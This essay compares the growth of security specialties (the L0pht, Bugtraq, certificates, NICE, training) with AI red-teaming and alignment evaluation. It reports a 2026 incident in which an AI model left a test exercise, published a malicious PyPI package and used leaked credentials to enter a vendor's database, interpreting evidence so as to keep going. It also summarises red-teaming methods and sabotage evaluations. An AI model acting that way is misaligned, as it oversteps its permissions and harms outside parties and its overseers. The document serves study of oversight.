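# How a new security specialty forms its workforce, standards and institutions, and the lessons for AI safety

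## What a security specialty is and what it has to build

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to misuse them. Some workers had this duty from the earliest days of shared machines, but the field took a long time to look like an occupation with distinct branches. A security specialty is one of these branches, with its own tasks, skills and recognised practitioners.

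Five of these specialties are useful precedents for testing AI. Penetration testers try to break into a system, with permission and within an agreed scope, then report the weaknesses they found. Incident responders work out what an attacker has done, stop it and get the system running again. Vulnerability researchers look for unreported flaws in software and hardware. Application security specialists work with programmers to keep flaws out of software before release. Industrial control security covers the computers that run power grids, waterworks and factories, where a badly timed test can damage equipment or hurt someone.

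Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them, now needs testers too. Their number, skill and independence determine oversight capacity, which is how much competent, independent examination of AI companies people can do in a given time. Computer security once had the same shortage of testers, so its history is the obvious place to look for what fixes the shortage, what fails and how long it takes. How far the comparison holds depends on what AI testers do.

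### AI red-teaming and alignment evaluation

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found they had very little in common. Some organisers told testers only to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Some gave testers thirty minutes, and others two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could have almost entirely different instructions.

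Their own experiment shows the practice in its automated form. The researchers gave an attacking language model a set of instructions that named a harm. At the most specific setting for physical harm, the goal was to get step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin. The attacker wrote 100 prompts for each of 45 sets of instructions, a standard algorithm refined them, and the researchers ran them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the results. Varying only the instructions changed how often the attacks worked. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. A reader can therefore learn little from a count of successful attacks without seeing the instructions.

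Alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions, for example by deceiving them. A case from September 2026 shows how it differs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

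Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the earlier context, were also much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic was assessing its own model, but it has also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

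In red-teaming, the tester acts with hostile intent to see whether the model gives in, whereas in alignment evaluation the tester looks for harmful behavior that nobody asked for. The PyPI case is close to the boundary between the two because the model had been asked to attack something in the exercise, though not the public.

The same people often test safeguards and evaluate alignment. The Red Team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a new method for breaking AI safeguards in February 2026. Two months later, the same team published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI tested four Claude models, two of them before release, in simulations where they helped with research inside an AI company. So far, alignment evaluation looks more like a task than a separate specialty, at least at AISI.

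### Two accounts of how an occupation becomes a profession

The sociologist Harold Wilensky examined the history of eighteen occupations in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) and found a typical path to professional standing. People begin to do the work full time, set up a training school, and then form an association. The association campaigns for a licence that keeps unqualified people out, and a formal code of ethics comes last. Wilensky attributed departures from this order to the struggles over power and status that all occupations have.

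The sequence implies that a new security specialty should train people before it sets any formal entry requirement, and that legal limits on who may practise should come late. Computer security has followed this sequence only in part. By 2013 it had degrees, associations, codes of ethics and many certificates showing that the holder had passed a test of knowledge or skill, but no general licence. The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, written by a US expert committee, explains why. A licensed civil engineer who approves a bridge can state with some certainty that it will stand under given conditions. Nobody could say the same of software, especially software under attack by people who adapt. The committee thought it was probably too early to license the field broadly. By that reasoning, AI testers are even further from a licence, because Anthropic's pre-release tests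 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the PyPI case.

Wilensky did not think most occupations would complete the journey. The main theme of the 1964 article was that very few would ever gain the authority of medicine or law. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, singled out a different point as its most original: a profession needs knowledge that is neither so general that laymen already have it nor so narrow that someone could easily program it. Part of that knowledge comes from books, and part from practice under supervision. (Wilensky added that many leaders of associations had read the article and asked for help in achieving professional status, an invitation Wilensky resisted.)

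The same article reports that, among 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, an orientation towards clients weakened both colleagues' control over one another and professional norms. This bears directly on third-party evaluators in AI, the people or organisations outside a developer that test its models or examine its practices. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access or fees has a very powerful client and, as yet, few colleagues to answer to.

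The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that earlier studies had paid too much attention to schools and associations and too little to the work itself. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he argued that professions compete for control of work, and that this competition determines their history. His evidence came from complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England and two American states. He found that lawyers competed mainly with corporations in America and with the state in England.

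Abbott's book *The System of Professions* generalised the argument in 1988, using abstract knowledge as the test of a profession. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on the book, quotes the central passage, in which Abbott argues that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but only an occupation with abstract knowledge can redefine its tasks, defend them and seize new ones. Medicine did this when it took over alcoholism as a medical problem. Occupations can also lose tasks. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review, describes how librarians reduced cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, to written rules, after which it passed to clerical staff.

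On Abbott's account, a new security specialty should expect a dispute with neighbouring fields over who does the work, and one is already under way over AI red-teaming. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a branch of the older red-teaming of computer networks, which already has rules of engagement, threat models and procedures for disclosing flaws. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a security exercise, such as agreeing terms with the owner or scanning the system. Others in the dispute hold that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for AI flaws.

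Sinha and colleagues' argument is strong when an outsider attacks a product, because the attacker will use whichever part is weakest, but it is weaker for alignment evaluation. As they acknowledge, misalignment makes the software itself the adversary, and the closest equivalent in security is the study of disloyal insiders. In 2025 they wrote that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios, but the incidents Anthropic disclosed a year later happened on real systems.

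AI safety also has the kinds of competitors that Abbott found in legal history. AI companies employ their own red teams, and AISI is part of the state. Independent evaluators have to keep a share of the work in competition with both. The 2019 review concludes that the theory can show where control will be contested but cannot predict the outcome.

Both accounts also suggest that automation is a danger to the specialty. If a program can do most of the attacking, as it does in 190 of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, then running attacks is a poor foundation for a profession. People still have to decide which harms to look for, write the instructions and judge what a result means. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions still affect the outcome considerably, so experts have work to do, though it differs from what most people associate with red-teaming.

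### How long security took

Histories of security institutions often start in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. In response, the US government funded CERT/CC, a centre to coordinate the handling of such emergencies. The table shows intervals counted from 1988 and from 1970. Its last column applies the same intervals to AI, starting in 2022, when Anthropic published one of the red-teaming exercises in the review above. Other starting years for AI are defensible.

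| Security institution | Year | Years from 1988 | Years from 1970 | Same interval from 2022, with AI events so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm; CERT/CC | 1988 | 0 | 18 | 2022: Anthropic publishes a red-teaming exercise |
| ISC2, an association that certifies security workers | 1989 | 1 | 19 | 2023: the UK founds the institute now called AISI |
| FIRST, an association of incident response teams | 1990 | 2 | 20 | 2024: a survey finds that AI red-teaming lacks structure |
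| ISC2's first Common Body of Knowledge | 1992 | 4 | 22 | 2026: METR agrees to investigate incidents at Anthropic |
| DEF CON, a hacker conference | 1993 | 5 | 23 | 2027 |
| CISSP, a general security certificate | 1994 | 6 | 24 | 2028 |
| CVE, a public list that numbers known flaws | 1999 | 11 | 29 | 2033 |
| US Defense Department Directive 8570, requiring certificates (manual) | 2005 | 17 | 35 | 2039 |
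| NICE Framework, a US government list of security jobs and skills | 2017 | 29 | 47 | 2051 |

By this count, AI testing in December 2026 is where security was in 1992. In that year ISC2 finalised its first Common Body of Knowledge, an outline of what a security worker should know. The CISSP followed in 1994 and the CVE list in 1999.

The later dates in the last column are not forecasts. AI testers can save time by borrowing what security had to invent, and they have begun to do so. In September 2025, AISI published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards. But the National Academies committee warned that agreeing on what to test takes time, and that in a fast-moving field the knowledge may be out of date before the certificate appears. This problem is worse in AI. AISI reported early results from its sabotage evaluation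 in November 2025, and by April 2026 it had expanded the tests and was running them on newer models.

The choice of starting year changes the comparison. Around 1970 the US military was already using "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into its own computers. Counting from then instead of 1988 adds eighteen years to every interval, so the CISSP appears in year 24 and the NICE Framework in year 47. A fair comparison would then also move AI's start back, to about 2013, when researchers began studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier. AI in 2026 is thirteen years past that start. Security reached the same point in 1983, five years before CERT/CC was founded. One could also argue that 1988 is the right start because of that year's emergency, and that AI's equivalent is the run of incidents in 2026, which would mean AI has only just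 started. From either starting year, security took more than a decade to produce a shared list of flaws, and it took longer for an employer as large as the Defense Department to require certificates.

The institutions that came out of those years fall into six groups. Communities and conferences let practitioners find and judge one another. Training turns newcomers into practitioners. Certificates give employers some evidence of what a person knows. Shared vocabularies let two teams tell whether they have found the same flaw. Reporting channels carry news of flaws and incidents to the people who can act on it, ideally without legal risk to the finder. Accredited examiners are organisations that a recognised body has judged competent to test others, so buyers and regulators need not rely on a tester's own claims of skill.

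## How hackers and testers gained recognition: communities and conferences

In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists warned companies against hiring hackers, comparing this to employing burglars as bank guards (Matt Goerzen's essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024). By the end of the decade, many organisations were deliberately recruiting from the hacker underground. *Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022), a history based on archives and dozens of interviews, attributes the change to hackers themselves, who published security flaws openly and worked to change the public's idea of a hacker.

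### Publishing flaws and shaming vendors

A person who found a software flaw in 1993 could report it to CERT/CC, the emergency centre set up after the Morris worm, which would issue an often vague advisory. That November Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a flaw in full technical detail and nobody vetted the messages. This practice became known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that attackers already had the details, that administrators needed them too, and that vendors would fix a flaw faster once it was public. Opponents thought it helped attackers and amounted to extortion.

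*From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's history, describes the Bugtraq mailing list as a trading zone between the underground and the establishment. The first archived post discussed a recent CERT/CC advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida replied that it held exactly the information he wanted. People with NASA addresses argued with people from domains like dis.org. A hacker could earn respect there by posting something others could check. Chasin began moderating the list in 1995 because of the noise, and moderation later also kept out stolen credit card numbers.

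Some hackers dropped their nicknames around this time to take credit for discoveries under their own names. They also popularised the terms "white hat" for hackers who worked within the law and talked to vendors, "black hat" for those who did neither, and "grey hat" for those in between. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021), the summary of a talk on the same history, adds that a select group built relationships with journalists and released sensational tools to show how weak some products were.

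Microsoft was the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. At the Black Hat conference that summer, a hacker known as Hobbit described a series of problems in Microsoft's products, and the company's director of NT architecture interrupted from the audience to dispute a point about encryption. Microsoft employees then had a quiet dinner in Las Vegas with three of their most outspoken critics. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, while another, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes.

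The campaign went on for years. A group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program that let even unskilled people take over a Windows computer remotely. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company hired people from the hacker scene. One of them, Window Snyder, started a conference called BlueHat to bring in other hackers.

It is hard to say how much of this the shaming achieved. Goerzen and Coleman also mention the dotcom boom, the Y2K scare and the attacks of 11 September 2001, all of which brought money into security. The Code Red and Nimda worms, which spread through Microsoft software in 2001, came months before Gates's announcement. The hackers probably did not create the demand for security workers, but when it came they already had a public record of being right. A participant in these events, writing on the Shostack + Friends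 Blog, endorsed the history except on one point, saying that some hackers were already worried about government surveillance in the mid-1990s, earlier than Goerzen and Coleman suggest.

### The L0pht, from hat workshop to consultancy

The best-known of these groups was the L0pht (pronounced "loft"). According to Fisher's oral history *We Got to Be Cool About This*, it began in 1992 in a room in Boston's South End where two founders' wives made hats. Its members wanted it to earn enough to cover the rent, and then enough to pay them salaries. They sold L0phtCrack, a program that administrators could use to recover forgotten Windows passwords. Anyone who tried it could also see how badly Windows protected passwords. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in *L0pht in Transition*, credits such tools with forcing vendors to fix problems they had previously denied.

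On 19 May 1998, seven members testified before a US Senate committee. CBS News reported that they wore business suits and gave only their hacker nicknames. Mudge told the senators that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. According to The Washington Post (2015), they also argued that software companies had no reason to care about security because failure cost them nothing.

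The hearing helped the witnesses more than it helped solve the problems they described. The National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity When Hackers Went to the Hill* (2019) revisited the topics twenty years later. By then, federal agencies had gained many security standards but were still struggling to apply them. Infrastructure remained insecure, and makers of internet-connected devices were neglecting security just as the L0pht had complained that software makers did.

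The group's search for investors shows how little buyers understood what they were buying. Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), a later part of the oral history, tells how the L0pht offered a prospective partner, Cambridge Technology Partners, a penetration test as a sample of its work. The testers guessed executives' voicemail passwords and listened to them discussing the deal. They then negotiated knowing the most the company would offer. When the testers presented their findings, the executives realised what had happened and ended the talks.

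In January 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new consultancy. @Stake (2000) announced the deal along with $10 million from the investment firm Battery Ventures, and described the company as the industry's only independent provider of security services. According to Slashdot's *L0pht Gives FAQ of @Stake Merger*, the L0pht promised to keep publishing general findings the way a consumer magazine does. Companies were still wary. A month after the launch, Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* (2000) found no famous corporate client willing to say it had hired @stake's hackers, though the L0pht had already advised several US government departments.

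The promise of independence did not hold up well. Investors brought in a new chief executive, who soon fired Space Rogue, the member who edited the group's news site. The others did not fight the decision, and one of them, Kingpin, has been apologising for it ever since. Another, Weld Pond, recalled in the same oral history that they had hoped to be paid for the research they did at the L0pht, at a time when almost nobody paid for such work. In September 2003 Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Microsoft was a client of @stake, and Geer lost his job the week the report came out, though Microsoft denied any part in the decision. A year later the security company Symantec bought @stake. In eWeek's *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake*, a former consultant said turnover had already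 been so high that the best people might have gone.

Katie Moussouris, who joined @stake after the merger, told Decipher that she understood the grief over a lost craft but that commercial work had opened careers to many people. Goerzen and Coleman are more critical in *Hacking Security*. They think many hackers became less oppositional once companies employed them. Both views can be true, since @stake trained a generation of security professionals and the L0pht of 1997 would probably not have dismissed somebody for criticising Microsoft.

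### What the different meetings did

Security researchers had two kinds of conference. At academic venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which began in 1980, and USENIX Security, a committee reviewed each paper in advance to judge whether the method was new and the evidence supported the claim. At DEF CON and Black Hat, the audience watched an attack work. A demonstration proved that one product was broken at the time, which the vendor could not easily dismiss. It gave much less evidence about whether a whole class of systems had the same weakness, or whether a defence would last.

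People also found jobs through hacker and industry conferences. Moussouris went to @stake's launch party during the RSA security conference in 2000 because friends would be there, and a year or two later one of them asked her to join the company. Hiring through friends is quick, and the people hiring know a candidate's real abilities, but it does little for anyone without those connections.

The two cultures never fully merged. In 2019 Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake before running security at Facebook, opened his keynote at USENIX Security by saying that the audience was not his normal crowd. He complained that security specialists on both sides, himself included, had devoted their careers to technical flaws, while most of the harm people suffered online came from products working as designed, as when a man uses a social network to harass a former partner.

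Machine learning shows the harm of the separation more clearly. By 2020 academic researchers had been publishing on adversarial examples for about seven years, usually calculating the exact change each image needed to fool a model. That year Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of them lacked the right tools to protect their own machine-learning systems. The academic papers had apparently given defenders little they could use. The attacks in those papers were also not always the ones that mattered. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers seldom need such calculations, because simpler methods often work just as well.

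### Microsoft's red team and the public exercises

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, one of the oldest. The team probably began in 2018, since both Microsoft and the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, in a column for SC Media, give that date. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives 2019. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that a running joke at the time was that everyone in the field would fit in a 14-foot catamaran.

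The team at first attacked machine-learning systems much as security teams attacked other systems. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test their system* (2022) found that projects at both companies typically took six weeks to three months. When GPT-4 arrived, the team's tools no longer worked, so its members rebuilt them and widened the job to include misinformation, dangerous knowledge and psychological harm. They had to consider bored teenagers as well as foreign intelligence services, because curious, untrained users had found many of the best-known ways around a model's safeguards. By January 2025 the team had tested more than 100 products, and by 2026 it included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

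The first large public meeting place for AI red-teaming outside the companies was DEF CON, where a group called the AI Village has run talks and contests since 2018. In August 2023 the AI Village held the Generative Red Team challenge with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, and with White House support. Eight companies supplied language models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to make an unnamed model misbehave, choosing from 21 challenges, such as getting it to reveal a hidden credit card number or make false claims about a public figure. Humane Intelligence counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations.

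Its report on the event found that some of the most successful approaches looked like ordinary use, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story. A company therefore cannot easily tell from the prompts whether someone is attacking the model or writing fiction. The event's design limited what else anyone could learn. Participants had fifty minutes, which favoured quick tricks. They also chose their own challenges, and each model was tried on a different mix of them, so the totals cannot be used to rank the models. The event was better at showing thousands of people what red-teaming was. At the AI Village's 2024 contest, 495 people examined a single open model, OLMo, and had to write up flaws for a panel to judge, which is closer to the work of a vulnerability researcher.

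In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Humane Intelligence, describe three further exercises that the organisation helped run in 2024. The first, run with the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult US resident and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel guide invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The second was held at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Four model owners submitted products, and the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise. The third, run with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

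The step from the first exercise to the second matters most for building a workforce. An open contest found capable people without relying on contacts, which hacker conferences had done less reliably. Kennedy and colleagues also point out that the people able to do expert testing at scale mostly work for AI companies, so a way in for outsiders is useful. But getting a film guide to reveal spoilers does not show that someone can test a frontier model for deception. That work requires long simulated tasks, access to unreleased models and often the model's written reasoning, none of which a conference booth can provide.

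### Where alignment evaluators meet

Alignment evaluators mostly come from machine-learning research, and they present their work at conferences such as NeurIPS and at smaller events run by AI safety organisations. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, holds weekly seminars on technical research, governance and security, and in November 2025 it ran a day of talks where people from industry could question safety researchers. In March 2025 AISI helped organise ControlConf in London, a conference on keeping an AI system safe even if it is working against its users, which is a problem security specialists would recognise.

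AI security people and alignment evaluators share some meetings. How many of each attend is unclear, because programmes list speakers and topics but not the audience. The shared events seem small, and the largest gatherings still belong to one field or the other. Public red-teaming exercises have been held at DEF CON and CAMLIS, which are security conferences, while much of the work on deception and sabotage appears at machine-learning conferences.

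Microsoft also still had separate AI and conventional red teams in June 2026, although Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that they were increasingly working together. AI agents, which can use databases and make payments, combine ordinary software flaws with the newer kind, and Bryan thinks neither team can deal with them alone. This supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that AI red-teaming should learn from conventional red-teaming.

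### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Independent evaluators, unlike the L0pht, are criticized for being too friendly with the companies they test. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives held this view. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and careers and has funded much of AI safety. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

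Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares the Constellation building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has only about 35 employees.

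*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the people and money connecting AI companies, effective altruist charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's independence standard is too lenient about family, friends and former colleagues.

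The evaluators do not deny the ties. METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it will disclose any conflict it cannot remove. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR takes no payment from frontier companies for evaluations, and that it has to hire people who can judge the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments and who might otherwise work for them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to testing their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's conflict-of-interest policy and takes older, larger industries as the model for evaluators.

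This defence explains why the ties exist, but it does not make them harmless. However, a map of connections cannot show that any of them changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public, not anyone's conduct. METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider, given the full details, would trust an assessment materially less, and at least some outsiders plainly would.

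Hired hackers were distrusted for the opposite reason, that they seemed too hostile to be let inside. Employers responded with a crude filter, which was to reject people with criminal convictions. In 2000 @stake withdrew a job offer to Mark Abene, a famous hacker with a 1993 conviction. *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik* (Poulsen, 2000) quoted Space Rogue's account of the change, that companies that once refused to hire hackers now refused to hire criminals. Chris Goggans, a former hacker who had never faced charges, told Poulsen that a conviction would affect a firm's insurance and its staff's security clearances. The filter was unfair to people who had merely been unlucky, but it made nervous clients willing to buy the firms' services. A background check does not help when the concern is that an AI evaluator has friends at Anthropic.

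A later criticism is the closer parallel. In 1999 the security researcher Marcus Ranum asked what would happen to an industry that rewarded the people whose past behaviour had created the need for it. He advised readers who saw news of a shocking flaw to check whether its finder was selling the remedy. Some underground hackers took this criticism much further. From 2002, under the name Project Mayhem, they broke into the computers of colleagues they regarded as sell-outs and published what they found.

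The industry kept growing despite Ranum's doubts, partly because customers could check hackers' claims for themselves. Anyone with a copy of Windows could run L0phtCrack and see whether the L0pht was right. Someone who doubts an evaluator's report on an unreleased AI model usually cannot repeat the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, addresses a related problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody can develop standards while the evidence stays hidden behind private judgement. If companies published more of that evidence, evaluators' social ties would matter less.

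## Training: how newcomers learn the work

Most hackers of the 1990s taught themselves by taking systems apart at home and comparing notes with others doing the same. Some became very good, but an employer that needed fifty more testers had nowhere to find them. Over the next three decades, training companies, universities and governments built routes into the field that outsiders could follow. AI safety built its own routes in a few years, and most resemble a short research apprenticeship.

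### From a first course to unsupervised work

The SANS Institute, a US training company founded in 1989, sells courses that typically last six days and cost more than $8,000. Students in its incident-handling course attack and defend practice machines and finish with a team contest. Because of the high price, employers usually pay, so short courses mostly serve people who already work in computing.

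Contests cost much less to enter. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Anyone who breaks in can copy the string and submit it for points. DEF CON has held such a contest since 1996, and Carnegie Mellon University has run a free one for school pupils, picoCTF, since 2013. The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, which began in 2005, is closer to a real job. Student teams take over a small company's network and have to keep it running while professionals attack it and people playing its managers send them requests.

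A practice range is a whole network built for people to attack. Learners can't hurt anyone there, and the operator can reset it afterwards. Ranges and contests need very little marking, because learners prove they solved an exercise by submitting a flag, a hidden piece of text that is either right or wrong. Ten thousand people can therefore learn from an exercise written by one instructor without a teacher reading their work.

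They don't teach a newcomer how to agree a scope with a nervous client or persuade an irritated developer that a flaw is real. People learn that in firms. A junior tester usually starts on small jobs, such as a single website, while a senior colleague sets the scope and corrects the report before the client sees it. In 2022 the US Department of Labor tried to formalise more of this training with a 120-day apprenticeship campaign. Employers took on about 7,000 apprentices, but only around 1,000 were in private companies, and the military ran the largest programme.

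The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, brought universities into security training. In 1999 it designated seven universities as centres of academic excellence in security, and more than 400 colleges now hold a designation. The NSA checks that a college's programme covers a set list of topics, and it gives separate designations for research and for offensive operations. Employers can therefore know which topics a graduate's programme covered, but not how much of the work the graduate can do.

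Many of the same universities take part in CyberCorps, a US government scholarship that has supported students since 2001. It pays tuition and a living allowance for up to three years, and graduates then work in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. The programme produced roughly 4,000 graduates in its first twenty years, or about 200 a year. That is few for a country the size of the United States, but most took the government jobs the programme was meant to fill. The programme depends on continued government hiring. During a federal hiring freeze in 2025, graduates struggled to find qualifying posts, and those who never serve have to repay the money as a loan. A similar scholarship for a government AI institute would need the institute to keep hiring.

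### How the NICE Framework describes a job

By the 2010s, colleges, agencies and companies used different names for the same work. The NICE Framework, which NIST published in 2017, gave them a common list. Its main unit is the work role, a group of tasks that one person is responsible for, and a job can combine several roles. NIST lists the tasks in each role, then the knowledge and skills a person needs to do them. The first edition had 52 roles and also listed abilities, which NIST merged into the other lists in 2020.

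The role closest to penetration testing in the 2017 edition is the vulnerability assessment analyst. The table paraphrases a selection of its entries.

| Part of the description | Vulnerability assessment analyst |
|---|---|
| Role | Finds where systems and networks depart from approved settings or policy, and measures how well layered defences hold up against known flaws |
| Tasks | Carry out or support authorised penetration tests; check defence policies against regulations; keep an audit toolkit ready for use; write audit reports that recommend fixes |
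| Knowledge | Common threats and weaknesses in systems and applications; the principles and tools of penetration testing; relevant law and ethics |
| Skills | Run vulnerability scans and recognise flaws in the results; use penetration-testing tools; assess applications for weaknesses |

Breaking into systems is only one of the tasks on the list, and much of the rest is checking things against a standard and writing up the results. A college that designs a course from the list will therefore teach report-writing, which a student who learned only from contests might never have practised. The list doesn't specify how well a person must do each task, so two employers can use the same role description and hire people of very different ability.

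### When plant engineers and IT staff had to learn each other's trade

Industrial control security required knowledge that was split between two groups. Plant engineers knew what a valve did and what would happen if it opened at the wrong moment. IT security staff knew how attackers worked, but their normal habits could be dangerous in a factory. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it can shut out an operator during an emergency.

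NIST's guide to control-system security describes cases in which testers didn't know this. One tester ran a ping sweep, a routine check for which machines on a network are switched on, and an idle nine-foot robotic arm swung through half a circle. In another case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they strayed into the control network and locked it up. The utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

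GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, introduced the GICSP, a certificate in industrial security, in 2013 to address this problem. It developed the certificate with a group of companies that build or run industrial equipment. The syllabus combines IT, engineering and security, and SANS teaches a matching course. Engineers learn how an intruder moves through a network, while IT staff learn how controllers work and why they can't simply restart a refinery to install an update.

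The course could be short because both groups were already skilled. It had to teach each group the half of the subject it lacked, plus enough vocabulary for the two to work together. This is a useful precedent for AI, where security testers know about scope, evidence and hostile behaviour, and machine-learning researchers know how a model came to behave as it does. The industrial case also shows that combining two trades can take a long time. The GICSP appeared three years after the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and decades after plants began using computers.

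### How large the shortage is

Estimates of the security "workforce gap" run into the millions. da Gama and Perucica, in *AI is revolutionizing cybersecurity*, put the global shortfall at between 2.8 and 4.8 million people, without saying how anyone calculated it. (da Gama directs training at Fortinet, a company that sells security products.)

The upper figure matches a 2024 estimate from ISC2, the association behind the CISSP. ISC2 asked security workers and managers how many staff their organisations had and how many they needed, then scaled up the answers to cover whole countries. It estimated that about 5.5 million people worked in security and that another 4.8 million were needed. The second figure is an estimate of need, not a count of vacancies. A manager who believes a team needs twenty people may have the budget for only ten, and respondents to the same survey named lack of money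 as the main cause of their shortages. Graduates can therefore struggle to find a first job even if the estimate is correct.

Counting job adverts gives a much smaller number. CyberSeek, a US site with government funding, finds roughly half a million adverts a year in the United States. This method measures something employers did, but a company may advertise one post in several places or leave up an advert it has no plan to fill. Some adverts are also for general IT jobs with a security component. ISC2 left the gap estimate out of its 2025 study and wrote about skills instead.

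Employers' answers have moved in the same direction. In SANS's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report*, produced with GIAC, 60% of organisations named missing skills as their main workforce problem and 40% named too few people. A year earlier the split was 52% to 48%. The survey had 947 respondents, mostly security leaders, and more than half were in North America. Respondents apparently had to choose one answer, since the two add up to 100% in both years, but an organisation can have both problems. SANS also sells training, so it has an interest in a finding that skills are missing, much as ISC2 had an interest in a large gap.

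In the survey, only 4% of organisations had trouble filling entry-level posts, while 55% of senior hires took six months or longer. Organisations that had cut roles because of AI most often cut security analysts, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. Beginners used to learn the trade in those jobs, so employers are competing for experienced people while removing some of the posts where people gain that experience. SANS found that limits on time and budget also block training for existing staff.

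### Routes into AI safety in late 2026

Newcomers to AI safety mostly enter through fellowships, which pay them to work on a research project under a mentor for a few months. These fellowships were on course to produce some 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. The field has no equivalent of the entry-level security analyst job, where a beginner could spend two years looking at alerts.

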